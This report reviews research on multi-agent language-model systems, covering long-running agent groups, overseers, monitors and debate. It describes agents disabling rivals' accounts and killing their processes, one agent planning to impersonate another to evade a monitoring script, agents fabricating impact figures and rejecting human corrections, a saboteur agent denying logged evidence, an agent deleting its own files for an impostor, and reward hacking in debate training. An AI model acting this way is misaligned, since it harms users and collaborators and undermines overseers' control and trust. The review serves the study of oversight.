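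An agent can also make the opposite mistake and assume that its message had no effect because nobody mentioned it. It may then repeat a point the others have already accepted, which uses up space in their contexts and can make one piece of evidence look like several. If the harness never delivered the message, the agent may think the others are being stubborn and argue more forcefully, which won't help if the new message is lost too. Or it may give up, even though it has the fact that would settle the question.

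The agent can learn more by asking a question that the others could answer only if they had the message. Asking "Do you agree about freight?" invites another polite reply, so the agent could instead ask, "What does Arden charge per valve once freight is included, and which supplier does that make cheaper?" The right answer, €9.90 and Belmont, shows that the others have the figure and can use it, although they may still vote for Arden. But the question also draws attention to the figure, as a researcher's question to a rebuilt prompt does, so the answer is weaker evidence of whether the original message worked.

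A harness can help by showing an agent which other agents had its message in their latest prompts and how each one's choice changed afterwards. The agent would then know whether to send the message again or give a better reason. To find out whether the message caused a change, someone would still have to rerun the discussion without it. In the experiments described here, researchers measured agents' influence from outside and did not ask agents to estimate their own, so it is unclear how often agents misjudge it.

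## Groups of agents left to run for hours or weeks

Most of the experiments described so far end after a few rounds of messages. Companies and researchers have also left groups of agents running for hours or weeks, with real computers, shared files, forums, and notes that carry over from one session to the next. In these longer runs, a mistake can spread into records that other agents rely on, and things happen that nobody planned. Many of these events happened only once, and without a second run with one thing changed, their causes are often a matter of interpretation.

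### Swarms that build a game

In the study that also tested hidden profiles, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and each group shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. To add work to the shared code, an agent opened a *pull request*, a proposal to merge its changes.

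In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the decline was steepest for these two models.

Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely by staying out of one another's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. If an agent wrote a share $s_f$ of each file $f$, its score is

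$$\frac{\sum_f s_f\,(1-s_f)}{\sum_f s_f}.$$

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, and one that never touched a shared file scores 0. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively high sharing score, and even that score was low. A high merge rate is therefore weak evidence that agents took account of one another's work. It is also no evidence of a good product, since every group's game had a baffling interface and was very hard to learn.

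Anthropic tried three prompts. One simply told agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and the third named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, though Anthropic's published merge and sharing figures are averages over all three, so they can't be used to check for a smaller effect. A title in a prompt may have little effect if the harness gives its holder no extra powers. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a company of agents, set up by the journalist Evan Ratliff, in which the chief executive had no technical control over the others.

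Agents need less coordination when their tasks don't depend on one another. In another test, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. Within those directories, both approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw, so much of the group's advantage may have come from choosing where to look rather than from talking.

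### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. They worked on the same machine for up to four hours, and none knew at first that the others existed.

Agents on every model soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

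An agent whose work keeps disappearing can't tell from that alone whether the cause is a saboteur, a faulty script or a colleague with different instructions. The same problem arose with the delivery date that another agent may have changed, except that here the agents could ask each other. The belief in sabotage also became true once one agent acted on it and began shutting down the others' programs.

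Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and classified each ending as force (one agent locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), truce, or no settlement. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The classification covers only the endings, and in some Mythos 5 episodes an agent locked the others out and later restored their access.

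Even when agents made a truce, users could end up without what they had asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up their assigned tasks. One agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

With 120 episodes per model, these results are much stronger evidence than a single anecdote. However, Anthropic does not report a condition in which the agents knew about one another from the start, so it's unclear how much of the conflict came from missing information. Anthropic also tested only its own models and classified the outcomes itself, so an independent replication would be valuable, especially for the finding that some newer models behave better.

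### How a guess becomes a recorded fact

In AI Village, agents from several companies share a group chat and work towards common goals for one to three weeks at a time. The research group AI Digest started it with four agents running for two hours a day, and it now has 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer and wrote about it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

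In that setup, an agent takes one action per turn, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to its memory file, which the harness includes in later prompts. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues with the shorter version.

Each time an agent summarizes its notes, it may drop a qualification. Suppose an agent notes that a charity "may be interested, not confirmed", and each later summary has an 80% chance of keeping the qualification. The chance that it survives five summaries is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Once it is gone, the agent can recover it only from an older record. Kozobarich found that agents often catch such errors within a session by checking their action logs, but that after enough summaries only the conclusion is left.

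In one project, the agents built a web tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, which was probably automated. The agents treated the reply as a sign that the tool was useful and recorded in memory that future messages should mention the reply. By the end of the campaign, they were claiming that Heifer's teams used the tool to check eligibility for more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%. The agents invented these figures, so the loss of doubts from memory can't explain all of this. But an agent that inherits the claim without the original email has little reason to question it.

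People could not always correct such records. In another case, the agents spent a day looking for a document that they had made up. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents interpreted this as gaslighting. A later history of the Village praised them for trusting their shared experience, although their logs were evidence only that they had searched for the document.

The agents also leave themselves handoff notes and lists of lessons, but rarely reread them. They can search the Village's history, yet they rediscover lessons they have already written down.

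### The saboteur game

Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a sabotage exercise in which 12 Village agents built a role-playing game together. Each morning, every agent secretly rolled a virtual die. An agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip a reference to an egg into the game. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote out suspects.

GPT-5.1 became a saboteur on the first day. It planned to write the team's procedure for detecting eggs, which would have made it easier to hide one later, but did not follow through. Tekofsky writes in one place that the model forgot to sabotage the game and in another that it got cold feet. If it forgot, its memory failed, and its later prompts would show whether the harness had dropped the saboteur role from them or the model had failed to use that information.

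The other agents unanimously voted out GPT-5, although it was not a saboteur. Technical problems had kept it quiet on the first day, which made others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 translated irregular spaces in GPT-5's code into the letters E and G, and thought the result, EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, might be a hidden message.

The evidence was worthless because a random string of 14 Es and Gs contains "EGG" about 90% of the time, so almost any irregular spacing would have incriminated GPT-5. If the other agents saw this reasoning and accepted it uncritically, they had a responsiveness defect. The agents were also told in the rules to expect saboteurs, and without a saboteur-free version of the game for comparison, it's hard to know how much of the suspicion came from the rules.

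The agents also lost confidence in sound evidence. When Sonnet 4.5 was a saboteur, it accidentally revealed its role in a chat update and then denied having done so. Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. The other agents had no reason to doubt the logs, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had a role to hide. Yet some could not find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

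A false accusation could also persist after it was corrected. The group voted out an agent called Claude Code because of a technical failure, and an administrator later confirmed that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

### Memory across sessions and channels

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues), twenty researchers tested six agents for similar weaknesses, spending two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging services and memory files. They had email accounts and talked to people and one another on Discord, a group-chat service.

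One agent, Ash, correctly refused privileged requests from a person who had changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner, because the account's user ID was different. The same person then opened a private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or the warning it contained. There, Ash accepted the false name and deleted its own memory and configuration files at the person's request.

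In the reverse case, a researcher demanded that Ash delete the names of lab members from its memory. Ash removed them from its files and reported that the record was gone, but the current session's context still contained the whole conversation. When Ash later acknowledged knowing one of the lab members, a second researcher caught the contradiction. Ash accurately explained the difference between files and context, but the explanation sounded like an excuse.

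In a shared Discord channel, an agent called Flux saw its own messages tagged with its user ID and concluded that they came from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly described the mistake but didn't intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to recover. A harness that clearly marked an agent's own messages might have prevented this.

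Two other agents, Doug and Mira, responded well to each other, but the effects may not always have lasted. Doug explained to Mira how to download research papers. Mira tried the method and reported that it had no browser and that the website had blocked it. Doug then suggested a different link, which Mira used to get the file. On another occasion, Doug warned Mira that a researcher's requests looked manipulative, and Mira announced that it would refuse them in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so the warning may have affected only that conversation.

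These cases show that such failures can occur in a working system, but the researchers did not try to estimate how often they do. They recorded only some of their unsuccessful attempts, and people prompted most of the agents' actions.

### Agents that post without replying

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, is a much larger example. Science News reports, based on *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), that votes and comments there don't change the agents. The study covers about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February 2026.

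The study tested whether agents' posts became more like posts they had commented on. For each comment, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta = S(\text{agent's posts after}) - S(\text{agent's posts before}),$$

where $S$ is the average similarity in meaning to the post that the agent had commented on. As a control, they made the same calculation with random posts from the same day. Both sets of results centred near zero and largely overlapped. A second test found that agents didn't move towards the style or content of their own highly rated posts. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

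Li and colleagues summarise this as interaction without influence, but their tests measure only one kind of influence. These tests could miss an agent that accepts a correction in a thread but doesn't change the subject of its next twenty posts. The feedback test may also have had little data, because many posts received no votes.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the records of 148,000 agents, reaches a partly different conclusion. Agents, especially popular ones, tended to write most of their posts after their most upvoted post, which the researchers interpret as a response to reward. But attention may have been easier to get in the site's first days. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% when agents began checking the site more often in early February. An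 agent whose most upvoted post came early for this reason would have written most of its posts afterwards, even if votes had no effect.

Feng and colleagues have better evidence that agents react to what they read. When automated posts creating a digital token flooded the site, other agents discussed them in 886 posts, 305 of which were complaints. Still, among pairs in which one agent commented on the other's posts, only 2.9% had comments in both directions.

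Zerhoudi and colleagues also found little conversation in 1.3 million posts. In threads with comments, 91.4% of authors never commented on their own post. A classifier found no argumentative link between comment and post in 64.6% of pairs. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. This figure may be too high, because the site's interface made deeply nested comments hard to collect.

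The researchers attribute much of this to the harness. Every 30 minutes, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it. Agents rarely followed general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step on the checklist. An agent that never returns to its post may therefore be ignoring the replies, or the replies may never have been in its context. The researchers also say that agents have no persistent memory between sessions, although OpenClaw, the software agents use to join Moltbook, does provide memory files.

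Changes to Moltbook's rules had clearer effects. After the site limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, their average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. The comparison has no control group, and a limit can reduce activity simply because the server refuses further comments. Owners also steer their agents and have written some posts themselves, so not all activity on Moltbook is the agents' own.

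Moltbook could test influence directly by adding an upvote to randomly chosen posts and comparing what their authors do next. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a similar experiment on a site used by people, where one upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. The site could also include replies in some agents' checklists and leave them out of others', which would show whether agents respond when a message is certain to reach them.

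## Experiments with overseers inside the discussion

When people told the AI Village agents that a document did not exist, the agents did not accept the correction. Researchers have also built overseers into the system, as an extra agent or a program that watches the discussion and steps in. An overseer can give advice, which helps only if the agents use it. It can also act without their cooperation, for example by restarting the conversation or rewriting a text before an agent reads it.

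Few studies measure both how often an overseer notices a problem and how often the group recovers after it steps in, though we need both to judge an overseer.

### Feedback for a debate that is getting worse

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, had three agents with different expert roles debate for seven rounds. Each agent saw the messages of the previous round and the answer the group had last voted for. After each round $r$, the researchers gave the group's answer a score $M_r$ from 0 to 1 and calculated

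$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M_r - M_{r-1}.$$

The sum of these changes over several rounds is the last score minus the starting score. If it is negative, the debate has *problem drift*. Despite the name, the measure shows only that the agents' answer has become worse, not that they have wandered off the topic.

On summaries, paraphrases and translations, 75% to 89% of the debates drifted at some point. These rates are high partly because any drop in the score counts as drift, and agents kept making minor changes to the wording. On reasoning and knowledge questions, 7% to 16% of debates drifted. Without an overseer, the share of drifting debates that later returned to their earlier score ranged from 8.5% in translation to 45.4% on ethical questions.

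Eight human experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. The most common problems were a lack of progress (35%) and low-quality feedback (26%), and in 17% of cases the experts found none of the listed errors. The harness may have caused some of the drift, because it made the agents keep talking until round seven even though they first agreed within two rounds in 99% of debates.

Becker and colleagues built a tool to detect drift, DRIFTJudge, and tried two ways of responding to drift. DRIFTJudge is a language model that compares the answers from two consecutive rounds and judges whether the newer one is worse. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it caught 57% of the drifting rounds, but only 15% of the rounds it flagged had drifted.

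Together, the published figures imply that about 24 in every 1,000 rounds drift. DRIFTJudge would catch 14 of them and raise 78 false alarms. Its overall accuracy of 91% is lower than the 97.6% that a detector would achieve by never raising an alarm.

When a round drifts, DRIFTPolicy adds a fourth agent at the end of it. This agent's prompt lists the errors from the human study, and the agent tells the others how to improve the discussion. DRIFTPolicy works only if they use this feedback. The alternative, Regenerate, deletes the drifting round and has the agents write it again, without their needing to know that anything went wrong.

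The researchers tested both responses on 373 questions, using the correct answers to decide when to step in, so DRIFTJudge's mistakes did not affect the results. An average of 49.0 debates drifted without intervention, compared with 39.7 with DRIFTPolicy and 35.7 with Regenerate. The difference between the two responses may be due to chance, because the DRIFTPolicy result varied by about six debates between runs.

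These counts, from Llama-3.1-70B, show a 19% reduction for DRIFTPolicy. Becker and colleagues report 31% in their summary, and their conclusion links that figure to weaker agents. The test also favours Regenerate, because when the correct answer determines which rounds the agents redo, some second attempts will succeed by luck alone.

The researchers also combined DRIFTJudge with each response, so that detection errors affected the results. With agents on the small model Qwen2-7B, seven rounds of debate lowered accuracy by 3.66% without help and by 0.08% with DRIFTPolicy. With Llama, Regenerate worked better and reduced the loss from 4.65% to 2.59%. The advice evidently helped the weaker agents, though most of it must have followed false alarms if DRIFTJudge was as imprecise there as on MMLU-Pro.

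### Restarting a conversation that is likely to fail

An overseer can interrupt a discussion without understanding it. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) used a monitor that measures how uncertain an agent is when it names a suspect in a detective game. In the main version, one agent, Accuser, has a description of the culprit, and another, Intel, has descriptions of ten suspects. Accuser asks questions until it is ready to accuse someone, which ends the game.

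At each point where an agent writes a suspect's number, the model has assigned a probability $p$ to each possible next token. One of the monitor's measures is the entropy of these probabilities,

$$H = -\sum p \log p.$$

If an agent puts 90% on one suspect and 10% on another, the entropy is 0.33 with natural logarithms, compared with 0.69 if it puts 50% on each. A simple statistical model uses such measures and the number of turns so far to estimate the chance that the game will succeed. If the estimate is too low, the harness clears the conversation and restarts the game. The agents don't have to accept a correction, and they keep nothing from the failed attempt.

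The table shows the share of games in which the agents accused the right suspect, averaged over the published runs. "Random restart" means the harness restarted games at random, at most once per game.

| Model | No monitor | Random restart | Monitor, one restart | Monitor, two restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.9% | 62.5% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 69.0% |
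| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 62.6% | 68.3% | 69.2% |

Restarting games at random helped little, so most of the gain came from restarting the right ones. Accuser and Intel had separate monitors, each with its own limit on restarts, so a game could restart more often than the column headings suggest.

Restarting the whole conversation also mattered. When the harness redid only the step of the agent that had triggered the alarm, Qwen's success rate was 56.6%, no better than without a monitor. The other messages stayed in the channel, so the agent would reread any false ones on its second attempt.

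To see what the monitor was detecting, Barbi and colleagues read 50 cases in which it had raised an alarm. In 48%, an agent had shared false information, and in 16%, an agent kept asking about the same suspect. In 12%, an agent had lost track of its role or failed to recall a message. They found nothing wrong in the remaining 24%.

The monitor also missed many failures. According to the paper, 20% of games failed without an alarm. If this is a share of all games, the monitor missed about half of the failures, since roughly 40% of games failed when there was no monitor. The paper doesn't report how often restarted games succeeded, so we can't calculate a separate recovery rate.

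In a second test, agents shared a stock of fish that would collapse if they caught too many. Fishing can't be undone, so the harness only erased the latest discussion and had the agents hold it again. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the stock survived in 11 of 20 games with the monitor and 7 of 20 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This kind of monitor would probably not help the valve buyers, who were confident that Arden was the cheapest. Even if it restarted their discussion, they would begin again with the same task description and its price of €9.10, because a restart can remove agents' false messages but can't add a fact that was missing at the start.

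### Adding advice or replacing the text

SupervisorAgent, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, can do either. It oversees agents that search the web and run code. To keep costs down, it doesn't read every step. A simple program calls it after an error, after a set number of steps, when an agent repeats the same tool call several times, when another agent hands in a report, or when a text is longer than 3,000 characters.

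When called, SupervisorAgent sees the overall task, the current agent's part of it, that agent's recent actions and a summary of its latest step. If the agent seems to be wasting effort, the supervisor also sees what all the other agents have done. It then chooses one of four actions, depending on why it was called:

| Action | What the agent reads next |
|---|---|
| Approve | The original text |
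| Give guidance | The original text with a hint at the end |
| Correct the observation | A rewritten text in place of the original, with a note from the supervisor |
| Run a verification | The original text with the findings of a separate checking agent |

In the valve discussion, guidance would leave the price of €9.10 in the agent's context and add a hint about freight. The agent could read the hint and still choose Arden. A corrected observation would show only €9.90, so the old price could no longer influence the agent. But if the supervisor was wrong about freight, the agent would not have the original text to check the correction against.

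Lin and colleagues let the supervisor give at most two pieces of guidance per subtask so that it can't endlessly correct an agent that doesn't respond. The limit also means that an agent that ignores two good hints gets no further guidance on that subtask.

On the GAIA questions, the system solved 50.9% of the tasks both with and without SupervisorAgent. With it, the agents used 29.7% fewer tokens, counting the supervisor's own, but took 37% longer. The success rate fell to 47.9% when the researchers switched off only error correction, and to 48.5% when they switched off only guidance.

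Lin and colleagues conclude that both functions are necessary for good results. The percentages are based on 165 tasks, so the differences come to only five and four tasks. Both scores are also lower than the score with no supervisor, which suggests that some of the variation is noise. The paper doesn't report how many errors the supervisor noticed or how often agents followed its advice, so its detection and recovery rates are unknown.

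Shortening long texts saved the most tokens, but it can remove details that the agents need. Lin and colleagues attribute small drops in accuracy on some of their other benchmarks to this loss of detail.

One of their examples shows why success with a supervisor doesn't prove that its advice worked. To answer a question, the agents had to identify the brand of some dog harnesses in a photograph and find a story on the brand's website. Without the supervisor, they searched for a brand called RC Pets and found nothing. In the run with a supervisor, an agent was paging through 82 pages of Ruffwear's blog when the supervisor told it to search by date instead. The agents then found the story and the answer. The advice probably saved time, but the agents had already settled on Ruffwear when they received it. The run without a supervisor had gone wrong earlier, when its agents picked RC Pets.

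### Logging, revision and veto

An overseer that can block an action still has to deal with what the agent does next. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Anto and Vazquez had pairs of agents set prices as competing sellers. Such agents tend to drift towards prices above the competitive level. A regulator either logged the prices without stepping in, asked an agent to revise its price once, or vetoed the price.

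No form of intervention was best for every model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and a request to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level whatever the regulator did.

The agents' notes suggest a reason. GPT-5.4 mini treated the regulator's limit as a maximum and set prices just below it, while DeepSeek treated it as a target to exceed. In its notes, Claude presented the lower price as its own discovery about the market. A veto can block a forbidden price without the agent's cooperation, but the agent still chooses the next price, which can be legal but too high.

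These differences also make it hard for an overseer to check whether an agent has accepted the reason for a rule. Anto and Vazquez compared the agents' private notes, their public justifications and a form on which they disclosed their strategy. The form was the clearest, but none reliably showed how an agent understood the rule.

### An overseer that the agents don't know about

In the systems described so far, agents may be able to tell from a message that someone is overseeing them. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, tested what happens when agents aren't told about the overseer. Groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents worked for 15 turns. Some groups had a visible leader that sent summaries under its own name. Others had a hidden orchestrator that edited and redistributed messages, which the other agents received as automatic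 policy updates. The rest had no one in charge.

To check whether the workers had noticed the hidden orchestrator, Fukui searched their public messages and private monologues for words such as "censored", "hidden" and "manipulated". The search found 16 matches in 260 cases, but all 16 were about something else, such as political censorship.

The search therefore found no worker that referred to the orchestrator. Some workers may still have suspected it, because an agent might express suspicion in words the search missed or not mention it at all. A more direct test would be to ask the workers afterwards whether anyone had edited their messages, and to ask the groups without an orchestrator the same question to measure how often agents wrongly say yes.

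Fukui also found that when all agents had long ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher on a "dissociation index" than groups with a visible leader. In these discussions, an automated system made increasingly coercive demands. The index rises when agents write more private monologue and more protective language, and falls when they use more sexual language. Despite its name, it is not a clinical diagnosis.

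Part of the difference in monologue between the two kinds of group comes from the orchestrator itself. It used 43.7% of its actions for private monologue, compared with 21.5% for a visible leader. Its prompt told it to work behind the scenes and that the others didn't know it existed, so it had good reason to speak less in public. If all five agents acted equally often, the orchestrator accounts for about half of the difference.

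The workers also produced more monologue with a hidden orchestrator. It made up 11.2% of their actions, compared with 5.4% with a visible leader and 6.1% with no one in charge. The unexplained policy updates they received may have been enough to cause this increase, even if they didn't sense a hidden presence. Researchers could test this by sending the same updates from a fixed script, with no orchestrator.

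In a second task, agents reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group found at least one, whether the orchestrator was hidden, visible or absent. Fukui concludes that checking only the results would miss what happened inside the groups. But the scoring looked for keywords, and all 60 reviews of a specification without errors also contained at least one of those keywords. The groups also found each error at least 98% of the time, so the task was too easy, at least for this model, to reveal any effect of the orchestrator.

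The study doesn't measure whether workers followed the orchestrator's updates, so it can't show whether a hidden overseer is better or worse at correcting a group. Hiding the source does make correction harder in one way, because a worker has no identified agent to question when an update seems wrong.

### Two debaters who don't answer each other

In a debate before a judge, the overseer gives a verdict at the end and may take no part before then, like the moderators in most of Pitre and colleagues' debates. The judge relies on the debaters to expose each other's mistakes. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues and Zachary Kenton and colleagues each published early experiments with language models as debaters and judges.

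Suppose two agents debate the valve purchase. One argues that Arden's price is €0.30 lower per valve, which saves €3,000 on 10,000 valves. The other argues that Belmont is cheaper because Arden's quote leaves out freight of €0.80 per valve. If neither responds to the other's point, the judge gets two arguments that each sound reasonable. The transcript doesn't show whether the first agent disputes the freight charge, has no answer to it or never received the message.

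A reply would make the judge's task easier. If Arden's defender claims that the quote includes freight, the judge can settle the debate by looking up one fact. If the defender concedes the charge, the judge has nothing left to decide. Without a reply, the judge has to work out where the debaters disagree, and a weak judge may choose the one who sounds more confident.

Model judges can also fail to notice that both debaters are arguing for the same side. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a debate about whether the Earth is flat in which a system running on GPT-4.1 argued for its opponent's side. Human annotators failed the reply on all four criteria for that reason, while all six judge models passed it on all four. This single example doesn't show how often judges make this mistake.

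Researchers can reserve part of a debate for replies. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates about detective stories in which each side first reconstructs the scene, then argues that its suspect is guilty, and finally gives a rebuttal. Both debaters have the whole story and must not invent evidence, so each can check the other's claims. The format can't guarantee that debaters will address the strongest point against them.

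### What rebuttals add

The most direct evidence comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which compared full debates with debates that ended after the opening statements. In the three model pairings where debate helped the judge, the judge reached the same verdict in both formats in 94% to 99% of cases, with no measurable difference in accuracy. The critic's first message accounted for all of the improvement over *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from only one adviser.

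This result suggests a limit to the harm done when debaters deliver monologues instead of responding to each other. A judge that receives one good objection and checks it may not need to see the debaters argue about it. The judges in those three pairings usually checked, and had verified the claims in at least 91% of the debates where they reached a correct verdict.

In two other pairings, judges checked less often in debates than with a single adviser. With gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved verification fell from 82% with a single adviser to 31% in full debates and 16% in debates with only opening statements. With Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. Rebuttals seem to have prompted these judges to check more often than opening statements alone did. However, verification rates in these pairings could change a great deal without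 any change in accuracy, so more checking isn't evidence of better verdicts.

A rebuttal may be more useful in training, where a model learns from the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examined training in which a judge model supplies the reward. A debater can learn to persuade the judge without being right, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In the shortest format, a debater called Alice spoke alone. In the others, her opponent, Bob, replied, and in the longest, Alice then answered him.

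With a deliberately weakened judge, the longest format produced the most accurate trained model, and the judge's verdicts stayed most reliable during training. Alice alone did worst on both measures. With Alice's rebuttal added, accuracy under the weakened judge almost matched that of the two-speech format under the normal judge.

In that rebuttal, Alice learned to use bold type and capital letters and to accuse Bob. Bob also swayed the judge easily. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the debaters learned to address each other's arguments. Alice's opening statement did improve, which may explain part of the gain.

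These results are compatible. In the tests without training, the debaters' abilities were fixed, and the first objection usually gave the judge enough information to decide. Over long training, an extra speech changes which habits the judge rewards, and those habits can also affect the opening statements.

### Who speaks first and who speaks last

Turn order affects how much debaters can respond to each other. The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous turns, and each debater gave three speeches of up to 100 words, so neither could respond to the other in their opening speech or reply to the other's closing speech. Sequential turns allow more replies, since only the first of the six speeches has nothing to respond to and only the last gets no reply, but they always give one debater the last word.

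That study avoided sequential turns because Carro and colleagues had reported in 2025 that they can bias a judge towards the second speaker. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found an effect of speaking order when GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and the climate. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was less affected. Debates were still safer than a single adviser, because a confident but wrong adviser greatly reduced the judges' accuracy.

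Debater models also respond differently to turn order. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), GPT-4o was more persuasive with simultaneous turns and Gemini 2.0 Flash with sequential ones, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with both. The persuasiveness ratings measure how often a model won, not how often the judge was right. If the more persuasive debater is defending the wrong answer, a format that suits it will lower the judge's accuracy.

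Researchers can measure the effect of speaking order by running each sequential debate twice, swapping the speakers' positions the second time. If the judge's verdict changes with the order, the judge has responded at least partly to who spoke last. Researchers would need several runs of each order to rule out chance.

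## Telling a failed overseer from a failed discussion

When a group with an overseer gets the answer wrong, the overseer may have given bad advice, or it may have given good advice that the agents never received or didn't use. The final answer doesn't show which of these happened, so a developer who sees only that answer may replace a competent overseer or spend weeks repairing a working harness.

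### From a correction to a better result

Six things have to happen before a correction improves a measured result.

| Step | What has to happen | Where a failure belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The overseer notices the error | Overseer |
| 2 | It writes something correct and specific enough to use | Overseer |
| 3 | The message enters the contexts of the agents that need it | Harness |
| 4 | The message is still there when they decide | Harness |
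| 5 | The agents act on it | Agents |
| 6 | The outcome measure registers the change | Measurement |

The three valve-buying runs failed at steps 3, 4 and 5 respectively. In the first, the harness sent the freight correction to only one agent. In the second, it dropped the correction before the vote. In the third, it kept the correction, but the agents chose Arden anyway. A further run could fail at step 6 if the researchers' answer key used the listed prices and marked Arden as correct. If the agents then accepted the freight charge and chose Belmont, the good advice would lower the group's score.

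Let $c_k$ be the chance that step $k$ succeeds once all the earlier steps have. The chance that a correction gets all the way through is

$$c_1\,c_2\,c_3\,c_4\,c_5\,c_6.$$

If every step succeeds 90% of the time, the product is 0.53, so nearly half of the errors lead to no measured improvement.

A failure at one step can also start at an earlier one. A long message is more likely to be trimmed, and a vague one is easier to ignore. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) cites a study in which family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones. If agents don't act on a vague request such as "please double-check the costs", the failure may have started at step 2 rather than step 5.

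### Failed theory and failed implementation

People who evaluate health and social programmes have the same problem. *Program theory* explains it with an example from Funnell and Rogers (2011), in which a programme gives each participant seven apples a week to improve their health. One theory is that the apples work by raising vitamin C levels. If health doesn't improve, evaluators can find out where the programme failed only if they measured the steps in between.

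| What evaluators find | Interpretation | Equivalent for the valve buyers |
|---|---|---|
| No apples arrived | Implementation failure | The freight correction is missing from the agents' prompts |
| Apples arrived, but nobody ate them | Engagement failure | The correction is in the prompts, but the agents still use €9.10 |
| People ate them, but vitamin C didn't rise | Theory failure at an early link | The agents use the correction but get a wrong price, because the overseer misstated the freight charge |
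| Vitamin C rose, but health didn't improve | Theory failure at a later link | The agents use €9.90 but choose Arden for some other reason |
| Health improved, but vitamin C didn't rise | A different cause | The group chooses Belmont without using the freight figure |

In an implementation failure, people didn't carry out the programme as planned, so the result is a poor test of the idea behind it. In a theory failure, they did carry it out and the idea was wrong. Carroll and colleagues call confusing the two a *Type III error*.

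*Examining fidelity in the INFORM trial* describes a model of fidelity that divides the middle of the chain into delivery, receipt and enactment. Receipt means that people understood what they received and could use it, and enactment means that they did use it. An agent shows receipt by restating the €9.90 freight charge and enactment by using it in a calculation.

Health researchers mostly measure delivery. *Assessment of fidelity in individual level behaviour change interventions promoting physical activity*, a review of trials, found that 52 of 66 measures covered delivery, eight covered enactment and four covered receipt. Researchers who log only the messages between agents can't measure even delivery.

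### Eighteen points or forty

Suppose researchers take 200 discussions that contain an error and assign an overseer to half of them at random. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Discussions | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Overseer | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| Overseer, correction reached the agents | 45 | 27 | 60% |
| Overseer, correction did not reach them | 55 | 11 | 20% |

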